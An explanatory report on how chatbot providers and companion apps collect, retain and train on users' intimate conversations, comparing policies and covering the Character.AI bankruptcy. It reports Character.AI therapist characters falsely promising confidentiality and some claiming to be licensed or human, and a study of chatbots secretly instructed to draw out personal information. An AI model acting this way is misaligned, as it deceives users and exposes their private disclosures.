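# Training AI models on users' intimate conversations, and the problem of consent

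## What do people confide in chatbots, and how does a conversation become training data?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that its makers set by training it on huge amounts of text. Some of that text comes from the chatbot's own users. The company that runs the chatbot, called the provider, stores conversations and can train later models on them. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the public documents and settings of five large chatbot services and found that training on consumer chats, which are conversations on free or paid personal plans, is the norm. Training is usually opt-out, which means the provider uses the conversations unless the user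 switches this off.

Most of what people type into chatbots is routine, but some of it discloses intimate matters that they would share with few people, such as their mental health, sexuality, relationships or secrets. In an extreme case, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. The central problem is whether users meaningfully consent to training on these disclosures. That question is hard to discuss without knowing how common the disclosures are and what training extracts from them.

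### How often people confide

A June 2026 Pew Research Center report found that 49% of US adults had ever used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (cited in Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). A study in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health from it, as have almost half of users in severe psychological distress (summarized in Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*).

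Health surveys also show people confiding in chatbots, some of them out of embarrassment. In HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information*, nearly a quarter of people who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days had asked about mental health or emotional concerns, and 18% said they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults from the centre's standing panel. Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis* lists reasons from that survey for using chatbots, including getting health information that people feel uncomfortable talking about. Yet Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support.

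Surveys count a person who once asked about stress the same as one who writes every night, and they depend on what people will admit. Conversation logs avoid both problems, but outsiders rarely see them. The best-known public analysis, *Trust No Bot* by Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), is now dated because it covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It uses WildChat, a set of a million conversations from people who received free chatbot access in return for sharing their chats. The team sampled 5,000 English conversations, one per internet address, and had GPT-4 label the topics. Hand checks of a small sample found the labels 87% accurate on average.

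A commercial detector found personal details such as names, organizations or email addresses in over 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's makers had already run a tool to remove them. Almost 15% mentioned sensitive matters that such detectors do not cover, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Both numbers may include much that is not intimate disclosure, since many of the names may belong to characters in stories, and the researchers' list of sensitive topics included homework and fan fiction as well as healthcare (4.1% of conversations). The sample also probably has a higher share of risqué requests than ordinary chatbot use, because people could use WildChat to keep requests off their own OpenAI accounts.

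For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations in OpenAI's logs without anyone reading them. Each classifier asked a language model a question about the conversation, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. The team also collected 4,076 survey replies and ran a 28-day randomized trial with 981 people. Most users were neutral or businesslike, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content. A random sample of conversations used for training would therefore draw much of its intimate material from a few heavy users, each contributing many times. The main analysis covered only English conversations in a voice mode. In a separate comparison of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers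 flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones, so the rates in the main analysis do not apply to typed conversations.

The figures newspapers quote most come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 rates still held, each of the 0.15% groups would include about 1.5 million people a week.

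These estimates are uncertain, as OpenAI itself warns, because at such low rates even a small share of false positives can distort them. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would report a rate of 0.1% even if there were no real cases. The estimates also cover only acute cases. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a miserable marriage, or about depression without suicidal thoughts, appears in none of the three counts. So "a third of users" and "0.15% of users" can both be about right, because the first covers anyone who ever sought support and the second covers people in apparent crisis in a single week. Nobody outside the providers can say what share of the conversations selected for training contains intimate disclosures, which is the figure that matters most for training.

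### Why people tell a chatbot more than a search box

People have typed private worries into search engines for decades, and search companies keep those queries too. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that chatbots pose a different problem and lists five differences, two of which bear on why people say more. A search query is short and stands alone, whereas a chat runs over many turns, so the user ends up telling a story that includes family, money problems and fears. A chatbot also replies in a warm, conversational voice, remembers what the user said earlier and asks what happened next, while a search page looks like a tool that returns links. Participants in a Sentio survey described using AI as an outlet that would not judge them.

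A randomized trial by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, supports the point about the interface. It assigned 502 people to chatbots with different hidden instructions. The chatbots that offered empathy, shared relatable stories and promised confidentiality were the most effective at drawing out personal information, and participants saw little more risk in them than in an ordinary chatbot. The researchers had told these chatbots to pry, which no major provider has admitted to doing, but their other effective traits are close to what people like about commercial chatbots.

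Christakis's other three differences concern what the company can do with a conversation afterwards. A stored conversation is useful for more purposes than a string of keywords because it holds the user's feelings and reasoning as well as a topic. Search engines mostly use queries to rank results and sell advertising, and generally do not use them to train a model that writes new text for other people. An employee who reads a chat may see an illness, a quarrel and a debt together, rather than just the subject of a query.

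Christakis's claim that all this amounts to a difference in kind seems too strong. A year of one person's searches also reveals a story, though less explicitly, and Christakis grants that the two products are merging as search engines add chat and chatbots add search. The difference in training is the least affected by these objections.

### From a message to a training example

In an invented example, a woman types late one night: *I've been depressed since Oliver was born and nobody knows. My husband Mark thinks it's the night shifts at St Anne's.* The chatbot answers kindly, mentions postnatal depression and suggests that she see her doctor. She clicks the thumbs-up button and writes that she has never told anyone this before.

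The next steps differ between providers, and their documents do not contain enough detail for an outsider to follow them closely. Christakis finds that the phrase "improve the model" covers several practices: training future models, adjusting a trained model's behaviour, building safety classifiers, and general analytics and debugging. The stages below are standard in building language models, but a company may skip some or change their order.

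The provider's servers log her message, the reply and her thumbs-up, along with the account, time, device and IP address. This happens whether or not anyone ever trains a model on the conversation, because the service needs the record to show her the chat later.

**Sampling.** A provider with a billion weekly users has more conversations than it can use. It excludes those from users who opted out and picks from the rest, perhaps at random, perhaps by topic, length or feedback. This choice can affect how much intimate material enters the training set more than the overall rate of disclosure does. A team that wanted better answers about postnatal depression would look for conversations like this one, so a topic that is rare among all chats could be common in the training set.

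**Filtering.** Software looks for personal details and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. Here it should catch Oliver, Mark and St Anne's. The intimate content would remain, because the message would still describe a new mother who works nights and is hiding her depression from her husband. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the rule-based tool used to clean WildChat often missed personal details in untidy text, and that detectors built to find names missed sensitive passages that contained none.

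**Rating.** A contractor, a specialist or another language model then judges the reply, often by comparing two or more candidate replies to the same message. Any of these judges needs to see the message. OpenAI reports that more than 170 clinicians helped with its 2025 work on mental health, some by writing ideal replies and some by rating the model's. Even they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. OpenAI says it uses real conversations, among other means, to find out where risks arise, but it doesn't say whether the prompts the clinicians answered came from users.

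After this the conversation can go to four different uses, and they take different things from it.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest phase, in which the model learns to predict text of every sort. For a text of words $w_1, w_2, \dots$ the training process adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this sum smaller:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Pretraining penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the word that actually came next. If the woman's message is in the data, the model is trained to predict each of her words, and it becomes slightly better at continuing "depressed since" the way she did. Because the model is trained on her exact wording, pretraining can lead to memorization, the storing of particular text in a form that the model can reproduce.

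*Fine-tuning* further trains an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The formula is usually the same, but developers commonly count only the words of the reply, so the woman's message serves as context and the model learns how to answer it. Her disclosure can still end up among the target words, because sympathetic replies tend to repeat what they respond to ("it sounds as though you have carried this alone since the birth"), so counting only the reply may protect her less than it seems to.

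A *reward model* is a separate model that learns from ratings to score replies. Given a message $x$, a preferred reply $y_1$ and a rejected one $y_2$, developers typically train it to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as the preferred reply pulls ahead. The provider then trains the chatbot, by reinforcement learning, to write replies that score well. When the rating comes from the user, what this use takes is her reaction. Her sentence about Oliver is never a target for prediction, though the provider may feed it to the chatbot again as a practice prompt. What spreads to other people's conversations is a slight push towards replies of the kind that she liked. Her thumbs-up records that the answer felt good at one in the morning; it carries no information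 about whether she went to the doctor.

A *safety classifier* sorts messages into categories so that other software can act on them. To train it, the provider pairs the woman's message with a label such as "depression, no sign of suicidal intent". Training adjusts the classifier's weights to fit her text, but its output is normally a category or a score, so it is unlikely to reproduce her words. The drawbacks for her are that a person or a program had to read the message to label it, and that the classifier may later misjudge people who write as she does.

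### Uses that leave the weights alone

Providers also use stored chats for purposes other than training, which people can easily confuse with training because both use the same text.

With chat memory, the provider saves a note (say, that the user has a baby and feels low), and its software adds the note to the prompt when she returns. This does not change the model, and the note affects only her own account. If she deletes the note, later chats do not use it, but deleting a conversation does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. Memory could expose a detail to her husband if he borrows her phone, while leakage from training would expose it to strangers who do not know whose it is.

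Advertising systems use the text of a conversation to choose which ads to show the user. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on its free and Go plans. Christakis reports that personalization was on by default and that, for users who also had memory on, it drew on past chats and stored memories. A user could therefore see an ad based on something she confided, even if no model was ever trained on it.

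Companies monitor conversations for signs of danger while the service is running. OpenAI has described moving sensitive conversations to models that handle them more safely, and its *Update on mental health related work* mentions notifying parents about their teenagers' use and a planned feature to alert a contact an adult has named in advance. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes human monitoring by a very small group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Conversations can also inform outside testing. For an evaluation in August 2026, Transluce made its simulated users more realistic by using anonymized insights from OpenAI and Anthropic into how people seek mental health support from ChatGPT and Claude. It then ran over 50,000 artificial conversations with 77 model variants.

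In practice, monitoring can turn into training. When a monitoring system flags the woman's message, the flag can also serve as a training label, and a provider that uses flagged conversations to build its next safety classifier is training on them.

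## What do the major chatbot providers' policies allow?

Providers state in their privacy policies, help pages and chatbot settings which of these uses they may make of a conversation. These documents show what a company permits itself to do, which can differ from what it does. For example, a company that reserves the right to train on consumer chats may use very few of them, and one that promises to remove names may do it badly. Outsiders still study the documents because they cannot see the training data.

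### Two comparisons of the policies

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of six US companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following the links in it, and opening a new account with each chatbot to find notices that appear only there. They coded the documents by hand and checked one another's work, using a scheme based mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act. That law gives Californians the right to delete their data and to limit some uses of sensitive data, and requires companies to describe their practices in full, but it does not forbid companies to collect personal data.

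The team concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default, and that most put important details on secondary pages instead of in the main policy. The team had to read six documents to work out OpenAI's practices.

The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger for some companies than for others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in which Amazon told users of its Nova chatbot that it might keep their interactions to improve its services, including AI models. Their paper's table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". They also assume that a company that says it "may" train on chats does so, unless it states otherwise. That assumption is closer to a guess for Amazon, but it is safe for OpenAI, whose *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that ChatGPT improves through further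 training on people's conversations unless they opt out.

Christakis's more recent comparison covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek as they stood between February 1 and 23, 2026. Christakis examined the user settings more closely, recording each service's default, the steps for opting out and anything the user loses by doing so. The study covers adults' typed conversations, and Christakis did not audit what the companies do with them. It leaves out Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI because both are built into larger platforms with their own data flows. Four of the five services had training switched on by default. DeepSeek's policy permitted training and mentioned a right to opt out, but Christakis could not establish from its public documents what the default was or where to find the setting.

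The table draws on the two comparisons and on OpenAI's documents from August to November 2026. Rows dated February 2026 come mainly from Christakis, and those dated May 2025 mainly from King and colleagues. Companies revise these terms often, so some rows may be out of date, especially the last three.

| Provider | Training on consumer chats by default | How to opt out | What opting out costs | How long the provider keeps chats | Sensitive data | As of |
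|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls, or file a request in the privacy portal | Nothing; chat history stays | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Says it reduces personal information in training data; does not train on synced medical records | Aug–Nov 2026 |
| Google (Gemini) | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Saved chat history; outside the European Economic Area and UK, also personalization | 18 months by default (May 2025); up to 72 hours with activity off | Warns users not to enter confidential information | Feb 2026 |
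| Anthropic (Claude) | On since September 2025 | Turn off "Help Improve Claude" under Privacy | Nothing stated | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | Says it may de-identify data and trains models not to repeat personal data (May 2025) | Feb 2026 |
| xAI (Grok) | On | Privacy settings on X; separate settings on grok.com | No loss of access | Deleted and private chats: 30 days | Cautions users to share only what they are comfortable sharing | Feb 2026 |
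| DeepSeek | Permitted; default unclear | Right stated, steps unclear | Unclear | Not established | Not established | Feb 2026 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | On | No clear route | Not applicable | No fixed limit | No stated exclusion | May 2025 |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | On | Opt-out available | Not established | Limited period | Says it removes identifying details and sensitive personal data before training | May 2025 |
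| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently on | None described | Not applicable | No fixed limit | No stated exclusion | May 2025 |

### Why the companies want the conversations

OpenAI says on the same help page that training on users' content makes its models more accurate, safer, and better at solving a user's specific problems. Microsoft told users that more diverse conversations would help Copilot handle regional languages and cultural references. King and colleagues object to the label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", because it presents opting out as a refusal to help other people and leaves out the risks to the user.

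The companies' argument is somewhat persuasive for intimate subjects. Few people publish what they would type to a chatbot about a miscarriage, so a developer who wants good replies to such messages has few other places to find realistic examples. Relying only on volunteers might also skew the data, since the people most ashamed of a problem are probably the least likely to turn sharing on. These reasons support collecting some intimate conversations, but they do not explain why a company needs them from everyone who never opened the settings page. Whether leaving the setting unchanged can count as consent is a separate question.

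### What an opt-out leaves open

The new mother in the earlier example clicked a thumbs-up after writing that she was depressed. Even if she had already opted out of training, her click would allow OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, including what she wrote about her husband and her job. OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT* applies this rule to thumbs-down clicks too, and its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) contains an equivalent rule. xAI has the same rule for Grok, which Christakis found on a help page but not on the screen where users opt out. Google's promise not to train on chats after an opt-out also holds only for people who submit no feedback.

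The rule has a practical basis, because developers can do little with a rating without the messages it refers to, and rating is optional. But rating one reply gives permission to use the whole conversation. If someone confides in ChatGPT about an affair, then asks for a recipe in the same conversation and gives it a thumbs-up, the messages about the affair become available for training. Christakis recommends that companies stop treating a feedback click as an exception to an opt-out.

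Most providers also reserve the right to use conversations for security and safety even after a user opts out, which can include training safety classifiers. Anthropic, for example, says it may use conversations flagged by its classifiers to improve its internal safety models and advance safety research. Because providers look for signs of suicidal intent, opting out may protect some of the most intimate conversations least.

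ChatGPT's main setting for opting out of training does not cover every conversation. Voice mode has a separate control for sharing data for training. When people use ChatGPT without signing in, their choice applies only in the browser where they made it. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Trusted Access, its programme for sensitive technical work, even when the main setting is off. OpenAI says it does this to strengthen its defences against cyber misuse, and these sessions probably contain little intimate material.

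The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) collects complaints from a September 2026 Hacker News discussion, in which users reported that the training setting had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan. Several users in the EU replied that their setting had stayed off, and OpenAI said that it respects opt-outs. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people may have misremembered their settings or changed one control and later looked at another. The thread gives users a reason to check the setting, but it is not good evidence of a fault.

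Even an opt-out that works as described applies only to later conversations. Deletion has a similar limit. In the current version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated September 10, the company promises to remove deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account for training. A user who regrets a confession can therefore delete it from her history while a copy without her name stays in OpenAI's training data.

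### When the training choice decides something else

OpenAI lets users keep their chat history when they turn training off. Google, by contrast, uses one setting, "Keep Activity", to control both whether Gemini saves a person's chats and whether Google may use them to improve its models. With the setting off, Google keeps new chats for up to 72 hours, and the user can't return to them later. Outside the European Economic Area and the UK, the user also loses features that rely on saved chats, such as personalization.

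Google's link between chat history and training hardly matters for many routine questions. It matters more to someone who has been talking through a divorce for weeks, because much of the value comes from continuing earlier conversations. That person has to choose between continuity and keeping the conversations out of training. OpenAI offers both, which shows that the link is Google's choice and not a technical necessity. Christakis argues that such penalties make a user's agreement less voluntary, and recommends that providers offer separate controls for history, retention and training.

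King and colleagues placed Google among the companies without a clear way to opt out, although their table lists an opt-out for it. Both descriptions are understandable, because the opt-out exists but a user looking for a way to turn off training may not recognize it in a setting about saving activity.

Anthropic instead ties training to how long it keeps chats. Until September 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in, for instance by submitting feedback. Christakis notes that this had attracted people who cared about privacy. In August 2025, the company announced that it would switch to an opt-out. Existing users saw the new setting, already switched on, on a screen that required them to accept updated terms by September 28. New users see the choice when they sign up, which makes it one of the more visible opt-outs in Christakis's study.

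Users who leave the setting on also allow Anthropic to keep their conversations in its back-end systems for up to five years, while the limit remains 30 days for those who turn it off. A user who is happy to help improve Claude may not realize that she is also agreeing to the longer retention period. Longer retention exposes intimate conversations to other risks, such as theft by hackers, even if Anthropic never trains on them. Deleting a conversation overrides the five-year period. If a user reopens a conversation from before the change, the current training setting applies to it.

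King and colleagues report that all six of their companies seem to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, but their table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. OpenAI keeps ordinary conversations until the user deletes them, so it probably still has what someone confided to ChatGPT in 2023 and then forgot about. In May 2025, Google kept chats for 18 months by default, and users could change this to three or 36 months. But if human reviewers had seen a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, detached from the user's account.

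xAI's terms show how hard it can be to tell what a setting is worth. X, the social network through which many people use Grok, revised its terms of service in January 2026. Christakis reports that users now grant X a worldwide licence to use their prompts and Grok's replies "for any purpose", including training. Yet X also offers a switch that turns such training off. The switch may well limit what the company does in practice, but the licence leaves a user with less to rely on if the company changes its mind.

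### Temporary chats and business accounts

The safest option most of these services offer for a single conversation is a temporary chat, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat and xAI calls a private chat. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, add them to the user's history or create new memories from them, though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google, Anthropic and xAI also do not train on theirs, and Anthropic applies this even to users who have left its training setting on.

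Users can't easily come back to a temporary chat. In ChatGPT, saving one turns it into a regular chat, and the user's normal training setting then applies. People also have to think of using the mode before they start, when they may not know what they will disclose. Someone might open an ordinary chat to ask about sleep and, half an hour later, be describing the assault that keeps her awake.

Business accounts have the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on conversations from its Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare plans, or on what developers send through its programming interface, unless the organization opts in. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy automatically. More precisely, the default depends on whether the customer is an organization with a contract, since individuals who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Pro still have training on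 by default.

OpenAI's US policy warns that the administrators of a business account may be able to read its members' chats. If an employee asks ChatGPT about alcoholism on a company account, the conversation is excluded from training by default, but her employer may be able to read it. The business exclusion also covers companion and therapy apps that buy access to a provider's model, though those apps have their own privacy policies.

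### Sensitive subjects and health features

Most of these terms make no distinction between a message about postnatal depression and a request for a recipe. In the documents that King and colleagues read, only Microsoft stated that it removes specified kinds of information from chats before training, including names, contact details and "sensitive personal data". Other companies may do the same without announcing it. OpenAI now states, more vaguely, that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training datasets. In its US policy, it also promises not to process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, but this restricts profiling, not training.

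OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want the company to review or use, and Google gives a similar warning about confidential information. Christakis found that Gemini was the only one of the five services to display such a notice in the chatbot itself. These warnings are honest, but they conflict with the design of products that remember personal details and ask sympathetic follow-up questions.

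They are also at odds with features that invite people to share medical records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate area of ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and data from wellness apps. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI said in January that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, and promised not to use information shared in the new area to train its foundation models, the large models behind its products. In an early help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the company said the promise covered conversations, files and memories. It also promised not to use any of these for advertising, and to keep memories formed in the health area out of ordinary chats.

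OpenAI has since narrowed the promise. It opened the feature to US users in July, as announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, now governs the feature. The company still does not train on, or target ads with, the data it syncs from medical providers, Apple Health or Android's Health Connect. But it may train on conversations that refer to this data if the user's general training setting is on, as it is by default. OpenAI says it does this to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. These conversations can also create memories that shape later chats.

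The difference is large for intimate disclosures. Suppose a man connects his medical record, which lists an antidepressant, and asks whether the drug could be the reason he no longer wants to sleep with his wife. OpenAI is not allowed to train on the record, but it may train on his question unless he has changed his settings. The question names the drug and reveals far more about him than the prescription does. In the notice, OpenAI does not explain whether the new terms apply to conversations people had under the old ones.

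In March 2026, Christakis proposed that providers offer a "Sealed Mode" for health and wellbeing, with no training, no advertising, separate memory, short retention and very little human access. The first version of ChatGPT Health met the first three conditions on paper. The current notice limits the bans on training and advertising to synced data and no longer includes separate memory.

### Advertising based on chats

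Turning off training does not affect ads, which have their own controls. Users in the United States can stop OpenAI from using their past conversations to target ads. But even if they turn off all ad personalization, they still see ads based on the current chat, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls*.

Under its policy of August 24, 2026, OpenAI asks users in Europe for consent before using their past chats to personalize ads. Generic ads depend on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. The policy also mentions a free option without ads but with unspecified "additional limits". Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, points out that some reports told readers OpenAI would not use their chat histories for ads, which is true only of generic ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they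 just asked about* likewise found that the current topic is still used to choose ads when users decline personalization.

The September revision of OpenAI's US policy was also more about advertising than training. The sentence that permits training is unchanged from May. OpenAI added that it collects free users' ad history and interests, meaning which ads they view or engage with. It also now says that it receives information from advertisers, such as purchase records, whereas in May it said only that it "may" do so.

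OpenAI limits how this affects intimate conversations in two ways. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not anyone's chats. And in its announcement of the test, OpenAI ruled out ads near sensitive subjects "like health, mental health or politics". This second promise is about where an ad appears, so by itself it does not prevent a conversation about depression from influencing an ad shown later beside a conversation about holidays, if the user has left personalization on.

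Meta announced in October 2025 that from December it would use conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts people see on its platforms, but promised not to use subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to select ads. This restricts the choice of ad and not just its position, so it better protects someone who has confided an illness. Both promises depend on software recognizing the subject and on the company counting it as sensitive. A woman who writes that her husband has stopped coming home at night has disclosed something intimate, but neither company's list names that subject.

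## What do companion and therapy apps do with conversations?

Companion apps let people talk to an artificial friend, partner or therapist, so intimate disclosures are much of their purpose, whereas general-purpose chatbots receive them mixed in with requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets. One of the best-known companion apps, Character.AI, has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on it, according to a court filing cited in Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the app's records as including private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. A random sample of training data from an app like this would probably contain far more intimate material than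 one from ChatGPT.

### What Character.AI's terms permit

Character.AI says in its training disclosure that it uses people's interactions to train its models and that the data it processes and filters may contain personal information (cited in Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, this data can include voice recordings as well as messages.

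Whether users can opt out depends on where they live. DeleteMe, which sells a service for removing personal data from the internet, reports that Character.AI offers an opt-out to people in the European Economic Area and the UK. Hengesbach and Winters (*No license required*, 2026) found no opt-out for their American test account.

DeleteMe notes that the company also says it takes steps to remove personal information before training, but filters of this kind usually leave the intimate content in place.

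In its May 2026 privacy policy, Character.AI acknowledges that users may reveal sensitive facts, such as their sexual orientation. It then asks them, in a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, not to "include any sensitive personal information" in their interactions. But the platform hosts characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, and users cannot use a therapist character for therapy while following this instruction. The instruction mainly makes users responsible for what they disclose.

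The company may also use chats for advertising. Terms.Law (2026) interprets the policy in force since July 1 as allowing this, and lists "interests and preferences" among the data the company collects and can draw inferences from. This interpretation comes from an automated assessment, so it is weaker evidence than the company's own statement about training.

### Five "therapists" that promised confidentiality

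Hengesbach works for the US PIRG Education Fund and Winters for the Consumer Federation of America, both consumer advocacy groups. For their January 2026 report, one researcher chose five of the most-used generic therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. The researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with an antidepressant, and had one continuous conversation of about 100 to 200 messages with each.

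The researcher asked each of the five chatbots, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" All five said they would not, or not without permission. One therapist character called privacy its "top priority" and added, "That's a promise." The psychiatrist character made an exception for a risk of harm to the user or others. A real psychiatrist would make the same exception, so this answer probably sounded the most believable.

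None of the characters could guarantee this. In its terms, the company claims the right to "distribute… commercialize and otherwise use" everything users submit. Hengesbach and Winters also found that Character.AI may share user data with third parties.

Character.AI warns users in a line below the text box to treat everything a character says as fiction, and in a notice at the start of a therapist chat that the character is neither a real person nor a licensed professional. Taken literally, the first warning covers the promise of confidentiality, but the user's question was about the product rather than the story, and only the character answered it. The notice about licences disappears once the conversation begins, and one of the five characters described itself in its profile as "a licensed therapist". Hengesbach and Winters object that a direct question about privacy did not trigger any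 explanation of the company's actual policy. That seems like a fair complaint, since the company could detect such a question in much the same way that chatbot companies detect talk of suicide.

Five conversations with one invented user can't show how often this happens across the platform, although five out of five suggests that it is common among the popular therapist characters. Later court filings add less evidence than they seem to, because the promises they quote match answers from the January test word for word. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted one character's promise in October, and a coalition of state attorneys general quoted another.

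Characters also give false answers about other basic facts, such as whether they are human. In November 2026 Andelka Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, put that question to several companion chatbots. Phillips recounts in *The Ticker Tape* that characters on Character.AI, Nastia and Kindroid said they were human, while Pi said it was an AI. A language model playing a therapist produces what a therapist would plausibly say, including that it is human and keeps secrets.

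### What happens to the chats when the company is sold

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposed selling or licensing all or nearly all of its assets, so years of intimate chats could pass to an owner the users had never heard of. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) said the company would wind the platform down if no bidder wanted to keep it running.

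US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information if the company's privacy policy promised customers not to transfer it. The sale must then either comply with the policy or win the court's approval after an independent consumer privacy ombudsman joins the case. The wording of Character.AI's policy, which few users had read, was therefore important. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its policy already permitted the transfer. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider one, but an ombudsman joined the case in November.

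As Giella summarizes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data. By their count, the sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It would also include profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI assigned to users it had flagged. The states argued that under the proposed terms the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America separately warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the therapist chats.

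Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the opening bidder for the consumer platform one day after that company was formed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge required disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. On December 2, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million, up from its opening $10 million. The court has scheduled a sale hearing for December 7 and 8.

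Character.AI denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says that user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Many users probably want that, and some would be more upset to lose a companion than to see it change owners. But a new owner doesn't need permission to train on old chats in order to show them to users, so the court could allow the chats to be transferred and forbid training on them.

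The company has also agreed to exclude under-18 users' accounts and the associated data. This is a substantial concession to the states, but the transferred data may still include teenagers who registered as adults. The buyer also gets the AI models, which may have been trained on minors' chats before anyone removed them. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this, a claim that no court has yet upheld. For these reasons, the states asked the judge to exclude both certain sensitive data and the models trained on it.

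That request may be more practical than it sounds. Jones notes that, according to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it records the source of the transferred training data for each model and which consents and policies applied. If the records are good, the court could find out which models were trained on which chats.

Disney is instead buying a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The deal excludes users' data and chats, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Giella, however, describes the licence as covering AI technology. If this includes models trained on chats, Disney will get some of the benefit of the conversations without receiving them, because a promise not to share chats does not settle who may use models trained on them. Google obtained a licence to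 Character.AI's language model technology in 2024, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

### Replika, Chai and the Italian fine

Replika, from the San Francisco company Luka, gives each user a single AI companion that many treat as a friend or romantic partner. Its training practices are hard to establish. RoboRhythms, a blog about such apps, reports that Replika sends chats to outside companies whose models help write the replies, and that it bars those companies from training on the chats. A blog is weak evidence for a contract term, and even if the report is accurate, the ban would not stop Luka from training its own models on the chats.

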